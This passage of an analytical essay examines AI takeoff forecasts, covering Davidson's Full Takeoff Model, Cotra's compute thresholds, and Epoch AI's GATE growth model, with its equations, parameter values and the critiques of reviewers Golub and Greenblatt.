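
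| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Length of takeoff (years) | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 22 |
| 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 |

In Davidson's simulation the growth rate rises gradually instead of changing at a single point, but the reason for the trade-off is the same. The trade-off makes his labels confusing, because a narrow gap is an "aggressive" assumption for takeoff speed but delays AGI. The reviewer asked him to point this out wherever it came up. Davidson thinks that for AGI to arrive after 2060, there would probably have to be both a high training requirement and a narrow gap, since with a wide gap less capable AI would speed up the remaining progress.

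The trade-off applies only when the training requirement is fixed. When Davidson also varies the requirement, a lower requirement tends to bring a narrower gap and faster progress across it, so early AGI tends to go with a fast takeoff, the opposite of the pattern in the table.

### Objections to the trade-off

One objection is that the model ties the compute requirements for easy tasks to those for hard ones. Someone might become convinced that the hardest tasks need long training by trial and error, and so raise the requirement for AGI from 1e36 to 1e39 FLOP, while still expecting AI to reach 20% of tasks at 1e32. The gap then grows from four orders of magnitude to seven. Because the model makes the distance below 20% half the gap, the threshold for about 1% of tasks falls by a factor of 30, from 1e30 to 3e28 FLOP. "Wake up", which the model triggers when AI can automate 6% of tasks, happens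 about two and a half years earlier. If the lower thresholds are instead fixed fractions of the 20% threshold, the date of wake-up does not change, and takeoff lasts about 11 years instead of 8.6.

The best reply is that if tasks above the 20% mark are close together in difficulty, tasks below it probably are too, so one parameter can reasonably control both. That is plausible as a general rule, but it does not help when the new information is only about the hardest tasks. Davidson accepts that a different curve would change his results somewhat. But the trade-off does not depend on the curve, since a wider gap still makes AGI arrive earlier in the simplified calculation, which has no thresholds below 20%.

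The trade-off is harder to treat as a fact about the world. Changing only the gap shows what the model implies, but whatever makes the gap wide in reality may change other inputs too. For example, organisations might struggle to fit AI into more complex work. That would slow takeoff, but it could also make AI a poorer substitute for human researchers and keep developers from profiting from models that are expensive to run. Davidson's model can give a later date for AGI at the same training requirement if the gap widens from four to seven orders of magnitude, AI substitutes less well for human researchers, and developers cannot make up for a smaller training run by running the model for longer.

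A defender of the model can reply that, for a given training requirement and a given benefit from partly capable AI, getting that benefit earlier brings AGI forward. This narrower claim is hard to dispute, but it does not show that evidence for a slow takeoff is evidence for early AGI, because the cause of the slow takeoff may also delay AGI.

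## How automation speeds the approach to the threshold

A calculation with one growth rate before the 20% mark and a faster one after it shows why early automation brings AGI forward, but it takes both rates as given. The Full Takeoff Model recalculates the rate at each time step from how much people invest in AI and the share of the work AI can already do.

### One time step

Each step starts from the effective compute of the largest training run, E:

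E = S × H × M

S is the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020, H is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and M is how many dollars a developer spends on compute for the run. E is the product of the three, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. If S grows by 30% a year, H by 25% and M by 22%, then E grows by 77%. These are continuous rates, so growth of 100% a year means multiplying by about 2.7 each year, and 77% is about a third of an order of magnitude a year.

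The model then converts E into the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. In Davidson's best-guess run, this share rises from 20% at 1e32 effective FLOP to 100% at 1e36. A task counts as automated once AI can perform it and there is enough compute to run AI in place of everyone who does it.

The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical companion to the simulation, uses the share of automated tasks in three production functions, which are formulas that calculate output from inputs. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each also takes capital, labour, effective compute and total factor productivity, which is how much output a given set of inputs yields. The user sets the paths of labour and productivity in advance, and the model calculates the other inputs from the previous step.

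Each of the three outputs then raises one factor of E: software research raises S, hardware research raises H, and a larger world economy raises M. If automation lifts world economic growth from 3% to 7% a year, spending on the largest run also grows four percentage points faster. The *Takeoff speeds report* describes this link as conservative, because people who badly wanted more compute would probably use AI to expand chip production faster than the rest of the economy. The next step begins with a larger E, so more tasks are automated.

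Better chips and algorithms make the largest training run bigger, so AI can do more kinds of task, and they let more copies of AI work on the tasks it can already do. Better algorithms can run on every existing chip immediately, but a better chip design only helps as factories produce the new chips. The model therefore tracks the world's stock of chips separately from each year's production.

### How research becomes progress

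For both algorithms and hardware, the semi-endogenous research equation is

X(t) = X(0) × [Q(t) / Q(0)]^r

where X is either S or H, t is time, Q(t) is all the research input accumulated by time t, and r is the number of times X doubles when Q doubles. Each year adds I^λ to Q, where I is that year's research input. The parameter λ, which is at most 1, allows for the difficulty of splitting research among many people. When λ is below 1, ten researchers working for ten years achieve more than a hundred working for one year.

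Davidson estimates r at 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, which is about 14% more for hardware and 74% more for software, so research gets harder faster when r is smaller. Davidson also makes r fall towards zero as either technology nears its physical limits.

With a fixed research workforce, progress would therefore keep slowing down. AI can offset this, because better algorithms increase the amount of AI labour available for research. The *Takeoff speeds report* works out when this would be enough for software progress to speed up without new chips. If AI does all the research, this happens when r multiplied by λ is greater than 1.

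For example, suppose r is 1.25, λ is 1, and a population of AI researchers takes a year to double the accumulated research. Software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^1.25, or about 2.4, so the same chips can run 2.4 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling of accumulated research needs twice as much work, but it takes only about ten months. If r were 0.8, that doubling would take almost 14 months, and progress would slow.

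Davidson's estimate is only a little above the dividing line, and r falls as algorithms improve. In the summary Open Philanthropy published, he gives about a 65% chance that software progress would accelerate in this way for a time. A shortage of compute for experiments could also prevent it. Until AI can do all the research, people still limit its pace, and the production functions describe how much they slow it.

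### How automation becomes output

The *Takeoff speeds report* first gives a simple production function:

Y = K^α × L^((1−α)(1−a)) × C^((1−α)a)

Y is output, K is capital (machines and equipment), L is human labour, C is the effective compute used to run AI, and a is the share of cognitive tasks that AI has automated. The parameter α is the share of the work that capital does and that neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson sets it at about 0.5 for the world economy and 0.3 for hardware research. When a is 0, the compute term disappears and people do all the cognitive work, and when a is 1, AI does all of it.

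In this version, AI adds (1−α) × a × g to the growth rate of output, where g is the growth rate of C. If g is 100% a year, AI contributes more to the growth of research than rising human investment does once it has automated about 25% of research tasks. For spending on compute, which depends on the whole economy, the figure is about 45%. Automation therefore speeds up research before it does much to increase training budgets.

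This function understates how much the remaining human tasks can hold output back. It implies that enough AI labour on some tasks could make up for any shortage of people on others. The full model uses a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function instead, which can limit how far one task makes up for another. A version with only people and AI, which reproduces the limits Davidson gives, is

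Y = [(1−a) × (L/(1−a))^ρ + a × (C/a)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here C is the amount of AI labour, measured in human workers, and people and AI each divide their time equally among their own tasks. The substitution parameter ρ sets how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. When ρ is 1, the tasks are perfect substitutes. When ρ is below zero, the tasks with the least labour limit total output, however much labour goes into the rest. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5.

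Suppose AI automates half the tasks. People can move to the other half, which gives each remaining task twice as many workers. If AI only matches this level of output on its own tasks, total output doubles. If there is unlimited AI labour, the second term inside the square brackets shrinks to zero, and

Y = [0.5 × (2L)^(−0.5)]^(−2) = 8L

Output was L before automation, so it rises eightfold. Between these limits, AI that does ten times as much work per task as people do would multiply output by about 4.6.

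| Share of tasks automated | Lowest increase in output | Highest increase in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | About 2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times |

The upper limits depend heavily on ρ, which Davidson bases on evidence he calls weakly relevant. With half the tasks automated, the upper limit falls from eight to four if ρ is −1 and rises to 32 if ρ is −0.25. The lower limit stays at two because it depends only on people moving to the remaining tasks.

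The table also leaves out capital. Davidson makes a "wild guess" that unlimited AGI with no extra machines or buildings would raise world output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. On that guess, the world economy could reach the table's highest figure, 64 times, only if capital also grew a great deal. Software research needs little machinery, so its production function uses computing power for experiments in place of capital.

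If AI doubles the research done each year, algorithms initially improve about twice as fast. Later gains are harder to find, so the benefit shrinks unless research input keeps growing.

### When investment wakes up

In the model, growth in investment speeds up at "wake up", when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. (A footnote in Open Philanthropy's summary gives 3%.) The model uses this trigger instead of calculating how much investment would be profitable for companies. The world's workers earned roughly $50 trillion a year, so 6% of their work was worth about $3 trillion. Companies were then investing only tens of billions of dollars a year in AI hardware and software, so investment had plenty of room to grow.

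After wake-up, the workforce and equipment in hardware research grow by about 17% a year instead of 4%. The software research workforce grows by 25% a year, up from about 20%. The share of the world's compute that runs AI for software research also rises quickly, to a cap of about 20%.

The biggest immediate change is in the share of the world's chips that a developer uses for its largest training run. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts the realistic maximum at about 10% of a year's computing capacity, such as 30% of all chips for four months. In 2022, reaching that maximum would have made the largest run 1,000 to 10,000 times bigger. Davidson expected training budgets to grow faster than the supply of chips, so that by 2030 there would be room for only a 10- to 100-fold increase. This increase can happen only once, but it could cross most of a small effective FLOP gap.

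### From eight years to twelve to five

Davidson's first estimate of takeoff speed comes from a toy model in which people invest heavily in AI but never use it to do any work. The effective compute of the largest training run grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year while the run's share of the world's chips is rising, and by about 0.4 after that. If the rising share covers one of the four orders of magnitude in the gap, other factors must cover the remaining three. At 0.4 a year, this takes 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to eight. A gap of two orders of magnitude would take two or three years.

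The full simulation without automation takes about 12 years to cross the same four-order gap. It includes several sources of delay that the toy model leaves out or simplifies:

- Factories need time to replace the existing stock of chips.
- Doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their progress.
- Research becomes less productive as technologies near their limits.
- Spending on research and compute cannot exceed set shares of world output.

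Davidson doesn't say how many of the four extra years come from each.

Switching automation on reduces takeoff from about 12 years to about five. The summary from Open Philanthropy illustrates the size of this effect with another simple calculation. Let x be the fraction of the journey to full automation that remains, falling from 1 to 0. Without automation, progress has a constant speed of 1. With automation, its speed is 1/x, so progress is twice as fast at the halfway point and five times as fast with a fifth of the way to go. Takeoff covers the last 0.8 of the journey:

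Time without automation = 0.8

Time with automation = 0.8² / 2 = 0.32

The ratio is 2.5, close to the speed-up in the simulation. If x is also the share of tasks that people still do, the CES function increases output by a factor of at least 1/x. The calculation leaves out diminishing returns and the extra output from having more AI workers than people, so the match may be partly luck. The calculation still explains why most of the time saved by automation is saved late in takeoff.

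The acceleration also appears when Davidson runs the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. The table gives the median doubling times at different points before AI can readily automate all cognitive tasks.

| Quantity | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 years | 2.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.3 years |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.9 years | 2.4 years | 1.2 years | 0.2 years |
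| World output | 21.1 years | 8.4 years | 2.4 years | 0.7 years |

He calculates each median separately, so a column doesn't describe any single simulated future. Five years before full automation, both technologies are improving only slightly faster than five years earlier. Most of the acceleration comes in the last two years.

### Why the date moves from 2053 to 2043

Automation also changes when AI reaches the threshold. Davidson compares his model with Cotra's method twice, once with distributions and once with single values.

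| Calculation | Year |
|---|---|
| Cotra's method, median of the distribution | 2053 |
| Full Takeoff Model, median of 10,000 simulations | 2043 |
| Cotra's method, single requirement of 1e35 FLOP for transformative AI | 2050 |
| Full Takeoff Model, best-guess run with 1e36 FLOP for AGI | 2044 |

The 2044 date comes from the best-guess run, and 2043 is the median of the simulations. (Other published summaries of Cotra's forecast put her median at 2052.) The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years, presumably from a different version of the simulations.

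None of these runs gives 2040. Some accounts may use that date because Cotra's own revised median was about 2040, or because the option to use more running compute in place of training compute moves the best-guess run from 2044 to about 2039.

Open Philanthropy's summary attributes the earlier dates mainly to three things, including help from AI systems short of AGI and faster growth in spending. The help from AI brings the dates forward by about six years, because these systems speed up research and increase the output that pays for training. The faster growth in spending brings them forward by about two years, because Davidson's training budgets keep growing quickly past roughly $200 billion, the point where Cotra's would have slowed down.

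The third is trading training compute for running compute, which brings the threshold about five years closer. For example, a developer might train a model with a tenth of the compute that AGI requires and make up for it by giving the finished model a hundred times as long to think.

A computer that could finish a training run of 1e36 effective FLOP in four months would do about 1e29 FLOP a second, enough to run the 10 trillion AGIs in Davidson's estimate. With that much compute, a developer could make up for less training by using more compute to run the model, even if the trade were inefficient. In one of Davidson's examples, a model trained with 1e34 FLOP runs on enough compute for 100 billion full AGIs. Even if it did only as much work as a billion AGIs, it would do far more than the tens of thousands of people working on advanced AI software.

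How much this helps should depend on the task. Generating many answers and picking the best works well when the model sometimes produces a good answer and can identify it. It helps less when the model never produces one, or when identifying the best answer requires a long real-world trial. The five-year estimate assumes that developers can make the exchange across all the tasks needed for full automation, so it is less certain than success on maths problems would suggest.

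The effects of six, two and five years come from different comparisons, so they can't simply be added up to 13. The first two appear with the single-value comparison, in which the date moves by only six years, from 2050 to 2044, because other parts of the model push it back. These include slower initial hardware progress and a target that takes ten times as much compute. The five-year effect comes from switching on the exchange in the best-guess run, which otherwise leaves it out.

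The ten-year gap is the difference between the medians of two distributions, 2053 and 2043. The simulations behind the 2043 figure vary how much running compute can replace training compute, so they include some of the third effect. The effects also overlap. For example, if spending has already brought AGI forward, automation can save less time. Adding the separate estimates would therefore be misleading even if they all came from the same run.

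### Delays in using AI

In the model, AI starts work as soon as it can readily automate a task and there is enough compute to run it. Real organisations first have to test a system, change how they work and satisfy regulators. If these steps delay the help from early AI, AGI arrives later and takeoff takes longer.

Davidson replies that the delays should be short where they matter most for the feedback. AI research and chip production don't deal directly with the public, so he expects fewer regulations and less resistance from customers. This is a good reply for software and hardware research, but weaker for world output, which depends on many other industries using AI. In the simple production function, though, AI has to automate a larger share of tasks before it raises spending much than before it speeds up research much. Slow adoption in hospitals or schools would therefore delay AGI less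 than slow adoption in AI laboratories.

Delays in adopting AI could also shorten takeoff under some definitions. If organisations took ten years to adopt weak AI but only one year to adopt much stronger AI, the effects of both could arrive close together. The one-year limit in Davidson's definition of "readily" partly allows for this. He expects AI's effects on the world to grow more slowly than its abilities, though superhuman AI might suddenly remove the remaining obstacles. He also warns that the model's figures for world economic growth are probably too high because the model leaves out these delays.

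The model also assumes that people whose tasks AI has automated move to other useful work immediately. Davidson thinks this assumption matters most when AI automates whole jobs. If AI automates only part of a job, people can stay in that job and spend more time on the remaining tasks.

His adjustments for these delays and for possible sudden jumps in AI progress widen the range of takeoff speeds but leave the median at about three years. The 90th percentile rises from 12.5 to 20 years, and the 10th falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The adjustments account for ordinary testing and gradual release, but not for an unusually large effort to slow down because of the risks.

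### Why anyone would pay for it

The model's treatment of investment is harder to defend. Davidson calls it "a significant weakness of the report" that he doesn't model companies' incentives to pay for AI research and large training runs. In economic models that include such incentives, companies choose how much to invest by comparing the cost with expected profits. In his model, investment speeds up at wake-up whether or not companies can earn the money back.

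In his example of how this could go wrong, AI is very valuable to users, but competition or copying keeps developers from collecting much of that value. Developers might then be unable to raise money for training runs much above $5 billion, even after investors had recognised what AI could do. A higher wake-up threshold would represent this only partly, because the problem could continue after wake-up and limit spending throughout takeoff.

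Davidson lengthens takeoff by 30%, but this doesn't cover the possibility that investors never provide the money. The five-year takeoff therefore depends on investment growing roughly as he assumes. Davidson mentioned at the time that Epoch was working on a model in which companies invest to maximise profit. Epoch's later growth model, *GATE* (2025), also makes it costly to expand computing power and other capital quickly.

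## The compute threshold in Epoch's growth model

Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE) replaces Davidson's fixed trigger for investment with a planner that weighs what people would give up today against what they would gain later. The threshold for full automation still comes from Cotra, but Epoch AI uses a higher figure than Davidson did.

### A planner with foresight

GATE has three modules. The AI development module converts spending into effective compute. The spending can buy chips or fund research that improves new chips or algorithms. The automation module converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do, and calculates how many "digital workers" the available compute can run. A digital worker is enough AI to do one person's work on a task. The macroeconomic module combines digital workers with people and capital to calculate world output, part of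 which pays for the next round of investment.

Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, chips, the two kinds of research and other capital. It also divides compute between training AI and running it. In *GATE*, its goal is to maximise

∫ e^(−(β−n)t) × [c^(1−η) − 1] / (1−η) dt

where c is consumption per person, t is time in years, n is population growth and β is a discount rate of 5% a year. The parameter η, which is 1.45 by default, controls how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to about 37% of what it was. The planner is therefore less willing to make people poorer now for the sake of a future in which they will be very rich anyway.

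By default, GATE's planner knows in advance how much compute every task requires and that AI will eventually be able to do all of them. Davidson's investors react to what AI can already do, but this planner can spend money years before AI produces much of value. Cotra's number therefore also affects how much the planner invests from the first year, because the planner knows how far away full automation is. Optional settings let the planner doubt that full automation is possible, or undervalue research, as private companies might when others share the benefits.

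Expanding computing power quickly is expensive. If x is the computing power added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock, the default settings multiply its normal price by

[(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] / (8x)

Adding half the existing stock of computing hardware in a year costs 3.75 times the normal price, and doubling it costs ten times the normal price. Doubling the stock of other capital in a year costs only 1.5 times the normal price. Epoch AI chose the steep cost for computing because chip production depends on specialised equipment and materials, and a new chip factory takes about two years to build. Since 30% of computing hardware wears out or fails each year, the planner must pay about 2.3 times the normal price to keep the stock constant.

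GATE also differs from Davidson's model in how AI speeds up research. Davidson's AI does research directly, whereas research in GATE depends on spending:

Growth rate of efficiency = θ × (efficiency)^(−φ) × (spending)^λ

Epoch AI uses the same formula for chips and algorithms, with different values of θ and φ. It sets θ to match the current rate of progress, while φ accounts for further improvements becoming harder to find. The exponent λ is 0.14 for both, so spending ten times as much raises the rate of progress by only about 38%. The effect is this small partly because researchers duplicate one another's work and partly because research labour grows less than proportionally with spending.

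In this model, AI helps research by making the world richer, which leaves more money to spend on it. *GATE* presents this as a flexible approach, because the money can pay for people or for AI. But if AI researchers became far cheaper than human ones, a dollar should buy much more research, and the formula doesn't allow for that.

### From compute to automated tasks

The automation function has three parts. Let C be the effective compute of the largest training run, adjusted upwards for the benefit of running the finished model for longer. Let T be the threshold for full automation, G the gap in orders of magnitude over which automation rises, and f₀ the share of tasks automated at the start. Then the share of tasks AI can do is

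- f₀, when C is below T / 10^G
- f₀ + (1 − f₀) × [log₁₀ C − (log₁₀ T − G)] / G, when C is between T / 10^G and T
- 1, when C is above T

In the middle range, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points.

Epoch AI sets T at 1e36.5 effective FLOP by default and describes this as a rough central estimate from Cotra. Users can choose anything from 1e33 to 1e41, a range Epoch AI also attributes to her distribution. The default is about 100 times the median of roughly 3e34 that her weights suggest, and three times Davidson's 1e36. *GATE* doesn't explain the difference. A higher number might be reasonable because GATE's tasks include physical work, which Davidson's definition of AGI leaves out. But Epoch AI presents 1e36.5 as Cotra's estimate for transformative AI, not as an adjustment for a harder target. The bottom of the range is also high, above the central estimates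 of Cotra's lifetime and short-horizon anchors, which together have 25% of her weight.

The starting share, f₀, is 10%. Davidson's estimate that AI could automate less than 1% of tasks is much lower because f₀ includes work that ordinary computers took over long ago. Epoch AI calculated f₀ partly from the share of world output spent on computing. The figure also matches the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's finding that automation changed the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017.

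The gap, an idea taken from Davidson, is 55% of the distance, in orders of magnitude, from the largest training run at the start of 2025 (5e25 FLOP) to T. The paper's text gives 52% in one place, but its table and the online documentation give 55%. At the default threshold, the distance is 10.8 orders of magnitude and the gap is 5.9, so automation starts to rise at about 10^30.6 effective FLOP.

At 1e33 effective FLOP, AI has crossed 2.4 of those 5.9 orders of magnitude, or 41% of the gap. It can do the original 10% of tasks plus 41% of the other 90%, or 47% of all tasks. The table repeats the calculation for the two ends of Epoch AI's range.

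| Threshold (effective FLOP) | Gap (orders of magnitude) | Automation starts to rise at | Share of tasks at 1e33 | Upper limit on effective labour at 1e33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 4.0 | 1e29 | 100% | None |
| 1e36.5 | 5.9 | 1e30.6 | 47% | 5 times |
| 1e41 | 8.4 | 1e32.6 | 14% | 1.5 times |

Effective labour is the combined work of people and AI, and the last column compares it with an economy that has no automation. GATE combines tasks with the same kind of CES function as Davidson's model, but its substitution parameter is −0.65 instead of −0.5, so the tasks AI cannot do hold output back slightly more. The limits assume that AI labour on automated tasks is unlimited and that people can move freely to the remaining tasks. GATE can also be set so that people cannot change tasks, which lowers the limit for 47% automation from 5 times to about 2.7 times.

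Output rises by less than effective labour unless capital grows too. With capital fixed, five times as much effective labour gives about 2.8 times as much output. Even so, the same training run could make the economy somewhat more productive or remove the need for human work altogether, depending on which value in Epoch AI's range is correct.

An error in the threshold, T, affects the end of automation more than the beginning. The gap is a fixed fraction of the distance to T, so raising T tenfold widens the gap and raises the level at which automation starts to rise by a factor of only 2.8. Davidson made a similar adjustment by judgement, whereas GATE's formula always applies it. Measured from 20% of tasks, as Davidson measured it, GATE's default gap is about 5.3 orders of magnitude, compared with his four.

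Epoch AI describes this approach as similar to the one in Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In all three models, AI trained with more compute can automate more complex tasks, and this relationship works with any threshold. *GATE* credits the figure of 1e36.5 to Cotra alone, so the similarity is not evidence that Korinek and Suh rely on her numbers. The similarity also doesn't independently support her figure, because economists can accept that more compute leads to more automation without accepting any estimate of how much compute full automation takes.

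### What it costs to reach the threshold

GATE measures algorithmic efficiency relative to 2025 and by default limits further improvement to a factor of 10,000. Even at that limit, reaching 1e36.5 effective FLOP takes 1e32.5 physical FLOP. GATE assumes that a dollar of 2025 hardware can perform 1e18 FLOP in a year, based on Nvidia's H100 chip. The hardware cost is then

1e32.5 / 1e18 = 1e14.5 dollars,

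or about $300 trillion of hardware running for a year. The model's starting value for world output is $110 trillion a year.

Better hardware reduces this cost. In GATE, the computing power a dollar buys initially grows by 27.5% a year. At that rate it would be about 16 times higher after ten years, and the cost would fall from $300 trillion to about $20 trillion. The model limits hardware to 1e23 FLOP per dollar per year, 100,000 times the 2025 level, at which the cost would be about $3 billion. But progress in both hardware and algorithms slows as they approach their limits, which they never quite reach. When half of the possible orders of magnitude remain, the growth rate is half what it would otherwise be.

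Running the finished model for longer reduces the cost as well. GATE represents this with

C = (training compute) × ι^(1/m)

where ι is the largest useful increase in the compute used to run the model, and m is the number of orders of magnitude of running compute that can replace one order of magnitude of training compute. The defaults are 100,000 for ι and 2 for m, so C is about 316 times the training compute. A training run of 1e34 effective FLOP is then enough for full automation. With algorithms at their limit, this takes 1e30 physical FLOP, or $1 trillion of 2025 hardware running for a year.

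More realistically, suppose that after ten years chips are 16 times better and algorithms 100 times better. A training run of 1e34 effective FLOP would then need about $6 trillion of hardware running for a year, which is still about 6% of world output in 2025, not counting the extra cost of expanding quickly. The planner can spread the cost over time because GATE treats training as one continuous run that receives more compute every year.

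AI trained with less compute needs much more compute to run. With enough training, one digital worker on the hardest task needs 1e24 effective FLOP a year. Epoch AI based this figure on an estimate of the brain's computation, which it then raised. If the training run is smaller than a task's requirement by some factor, the compute needed to run the AI rises by the square of that factor. The smallest run that allows full automation is 316 times smaller than the hardest task's requirement, so each digital worker on that task needs 100,000 times as much compute, or 1e29 effective FLOP a year.

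With algorithms at their limit and 2025 chips, that is $10 million of hardware per digital worker. After a full training run of 1e36.5, the hardware would cost $100. The task is automated in both cases under the automation function, but at $10 million the planner would usually have people do it. Full automation in GATE therefore becomes technically possible first and has its full economic effect only after running costs fall.

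The limit on algorithms is at least as uncertain as the threshold. Epoch AI considered three rough arguments:

- A theoretical minimum for training an image-recognition system suggests room for about ten orders of magnitude of improvement.
- The comparison between Cotra's lifetime estimate and Davidson's training requirement suggests twelve.
- Past progress amounted to about four orders of magnitude since 2014, and Epoch AI thought another four more likely than not.

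It used the last of these for the default. (The paper's text gives the limit as 100,000 instead of 10,000. With that limit, every cost above that assumes algorithms have reached their limit would be a tenth as large.) If the limit were Davidson's factor of a trillion, reaching the threshold could eventually take only 1e24.5 physical FLOP, less than the largest training run at the start of 2025. The two limits differ by eight orders of magnitude, as much as Epoch AI's whole range for the threshold.

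GATE also leaves out a possible obstacle to very large training runs, the time needed to move data between chips. *GATE* cites work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that this could severely limit training beyond about 1e28 to 1e31 FLOP. Some steps in training have to happen one after another, so adding chips does not speed them up. The lowest training requirement, 1e30 physical FLOP, falls within that range, and the 1e32.5 needed without extra running compute is well above it. The planner might therefore be able to afford the chips for a training run that no developer could complete in a reasonable time.

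### What the simulations found

In its announcement of *GATE*, Epoch AI reported early results suggesting that investment in computing could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level at the time. Much of this investment comes before AI produces much value. The model's planner moves money from other capital into chip factories and data centres because it expects very large returns once AI can do most tasks.

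In GATE, the economy grows by roughly 6% to 60% a year during the period of automation, which is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3%. Growth accelerates as automation advances, and the largest increases come when AI can already do most of the work. The range includes the 30% a year that Cotra used to define transformative AI, but GATE calculates growth from the share of work AI can do instead of assuming it.

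Even with cautious assumptions about research, Epoch AI found that the world could within two decades produce enough effective compute to automate most tasks. This result does not depend much on the planner's unusual willingness to invest. According to Epoch AI's documentation, training compute has recently grown about 100,000-fold per decade. At the default settings, a training run 100,000 times larger than the largest at the start of 2025 would be enough to automate half of all tasks, counting the benefit of extra running compute. If that trend continued, it would reach this point in ten years and full automation in about 17.

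With the default settings, the planner spends 20% of world output on AI development in the model's first year, or nearly $20 trillion, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. One cause is that digital workers in GATE can replace people at every task, including physical ones, without robots or other equipment. The planner's foresight probably contributes too, because real investors don't know that full automation is possible or how much compute it takes. However, GATE leaves out technological progress outside AI, so AI cannot speed up research in medicine or energy, for example. Epoch AI expects that including this progress would make growth faster.

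In the model's documentation, Epoch AI warns that the results depend on the model's structure and settings and are not the organization's forecasts, and that the numbers are less reliable than the general patterns. The results may also contain numerical errors, because the equations are too complex to solve exactly. The software starts with a guess at the best investment plan and improves it step by step, which can fail for some settings. Epoch AI expects the model to perform poorly near and after full automation.

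The same documentation lists the most important parameters as the training requirement, the gap, and the returns to hardware and software research. The training requirement comes from Cotra's estimate, and the gap depends on it because Epoch AI defines the gap as a fraction of the distance to the threshold. The model has dozens of other settings, many of which come from a large economic literature.

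### Objections from economists

The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI, called GATE an impressive achievement and recommended publication. He particularly valued that it treats hardware and software progress separately.

Epoch AI describes AI as turning labour into something an economy can accumulate, like machines. Golub's one real disagreement was that the economy accumulates algorithms, software and specialised hardware rather than digital workers, since people start and stop copies of a model as needed. His objection is mostly to the description, because the equations already include the stock of hardware and the efficiency of algorithms.

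Golub considered the fixed substitution parameter a more serious limitation. It stays at −0.65 throughout the simulation, but AI that begins by doing routine work for experienced staff might later supervise or replace them. He thought many of the model's general predictions could be fragile if the relationship between AI and human workers changed over time or differed between parts of the economy. The objection matters most for the period of partial automation, because once AI can do every task, no human task is left to limit output, whatever the parameter's value.

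Golub also asked for a clearer explanation of why larger models should be cheaper to use on difficult tasks, since developers usually charge more for each word a larger model produces. GATE's assumption can still be correct if a larger model solves the problem directly while a smaller one needs many attempts. But the size of the effect matters, because the tradeoff between training and running compute reduces the training run needed for full automation by 2.5 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI took its values for this tradeoff from its own earlier study, which found that most individual techniques can shift only one or two orders of magnitude of compute between training and running.

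Using a planner avoids the need to model competition between AI companies. Golub noted that, with good enough markets, companies and households would make the same choices as the planner, except where the benefits of research spread to others. Epoch AI's optional correction for those benefits assumes that companies do too little research, and so reduces investment. Golub replied that companies might also do too much, because they are competing for a monopoly or because AI creates risks for others that the companies don't bear. He suggested adding taxes and subsidies to study how policy would change the results.

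Other economists doubt that the list of tasks is fixed. In the past, automation has created new work for people, and *GATE* acknowledges that some commentators expect this to prevent full automation. If new tasks that only people can do keep appearing, no single value of T marks the end of human work. A defender of the model could answer that AI above the threshold would learn new tasks as quickly as people do, but this assumes that AI's abilities are general enough, and Epoch AI did not derive that assumption from the amount of compute.

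### Objections from an AI forecaster

Economists worried mainly that GATE overstates how completely AI can replace people. In *Comments from Ryan*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt made the opposite criticism. He thought the model's treatment of the most important questions about takeoff relied on "fatal" assumptions that were "effectively equivalent to ignoring superhuman performance". He wanted to know how the model handled AI that gets better at research with more training, and whether very capable AI could build chip factories much faster or bypass the existing supply chain.

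He had spent about three hours on the review and skimmed some sections, and part of his criticism was that he could not tell what the model included. He asked, for example, how returns to software research fall near the limits of what is possible, which the published equations cover. He also asked whether including the compute used to run AI made any difference. At the default settings, including it reduces the training run needed for full automation from 1e36.5 to 1e34 effective FLOP.

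Greenblatt's main objection is harder to answer. In GATE, a dollar of research spending is no more productive when highly capable AI does the research, and adjustment costs follow the same formula however advanced AI becomes. Davidson's model includes at least part of what Greenblatt wanted, because AI does research directly in it. Greenblatt found it hard to see what GATE added to Davidson's model. The clearest additions are the planner's investment decisions and the rising cost of fast expansion.

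When he tried the online version, even its 95th-percentile scenario was much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He suspected, but was not certain, that no settings would reproduce his views. The model's structure supports his suspicion, because lowering the threshold makes full automation arrive sooner, but training beyond the threshold adds no new abilities. According to Epoch AI's documentation, the planner stops training AI once it can do every human task.

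## Effective compute measured against different base years

Effective FLOP resemble inflation-adjusted dollars, because a figure has no clear meaning until someone states its base year. A training requirement of 1e36 FLOP is harder to meet with the algorithms of 2020 than with those of 2025, which get more out of each operation. As an illustration, Davidson supposes that one FLOP of training with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. At that ratio, 1e36 FLOP in 2020 terms is only 1e35 in 2025 terms. In general,

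R(2025) = R(2020) / A

where R is the training requirement in the terms of each year and A is how many times more efficient algorithms became between the two years.

Cotra and Davidson state their training requirements in FLOP with 2020 algorithms. GATE starts in 2025 and sets algorithmic efficiency to 1 that year, so its effective FLOP are FLOP with 2025 algorithms. But its threshold for full automation, 10^36.5 effective FLOP, comes from Cotra, and Epoch AI should have divided her figure by the gain in algorithmic efficiency from 2020 to 2025 before using it.

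### Whether Epoch AI converted the figure

*GATE* does not mention a conversion anywhere, including in the appendix that credits the threshold to Cotra, the chapter that defines effective compute and the appendix that defends the concept. Epoch AI again measures software efficiency relative to 2025 in the model's documentation. A shorter documentation page refers readers to the paper for the reasoning behind each parameter.

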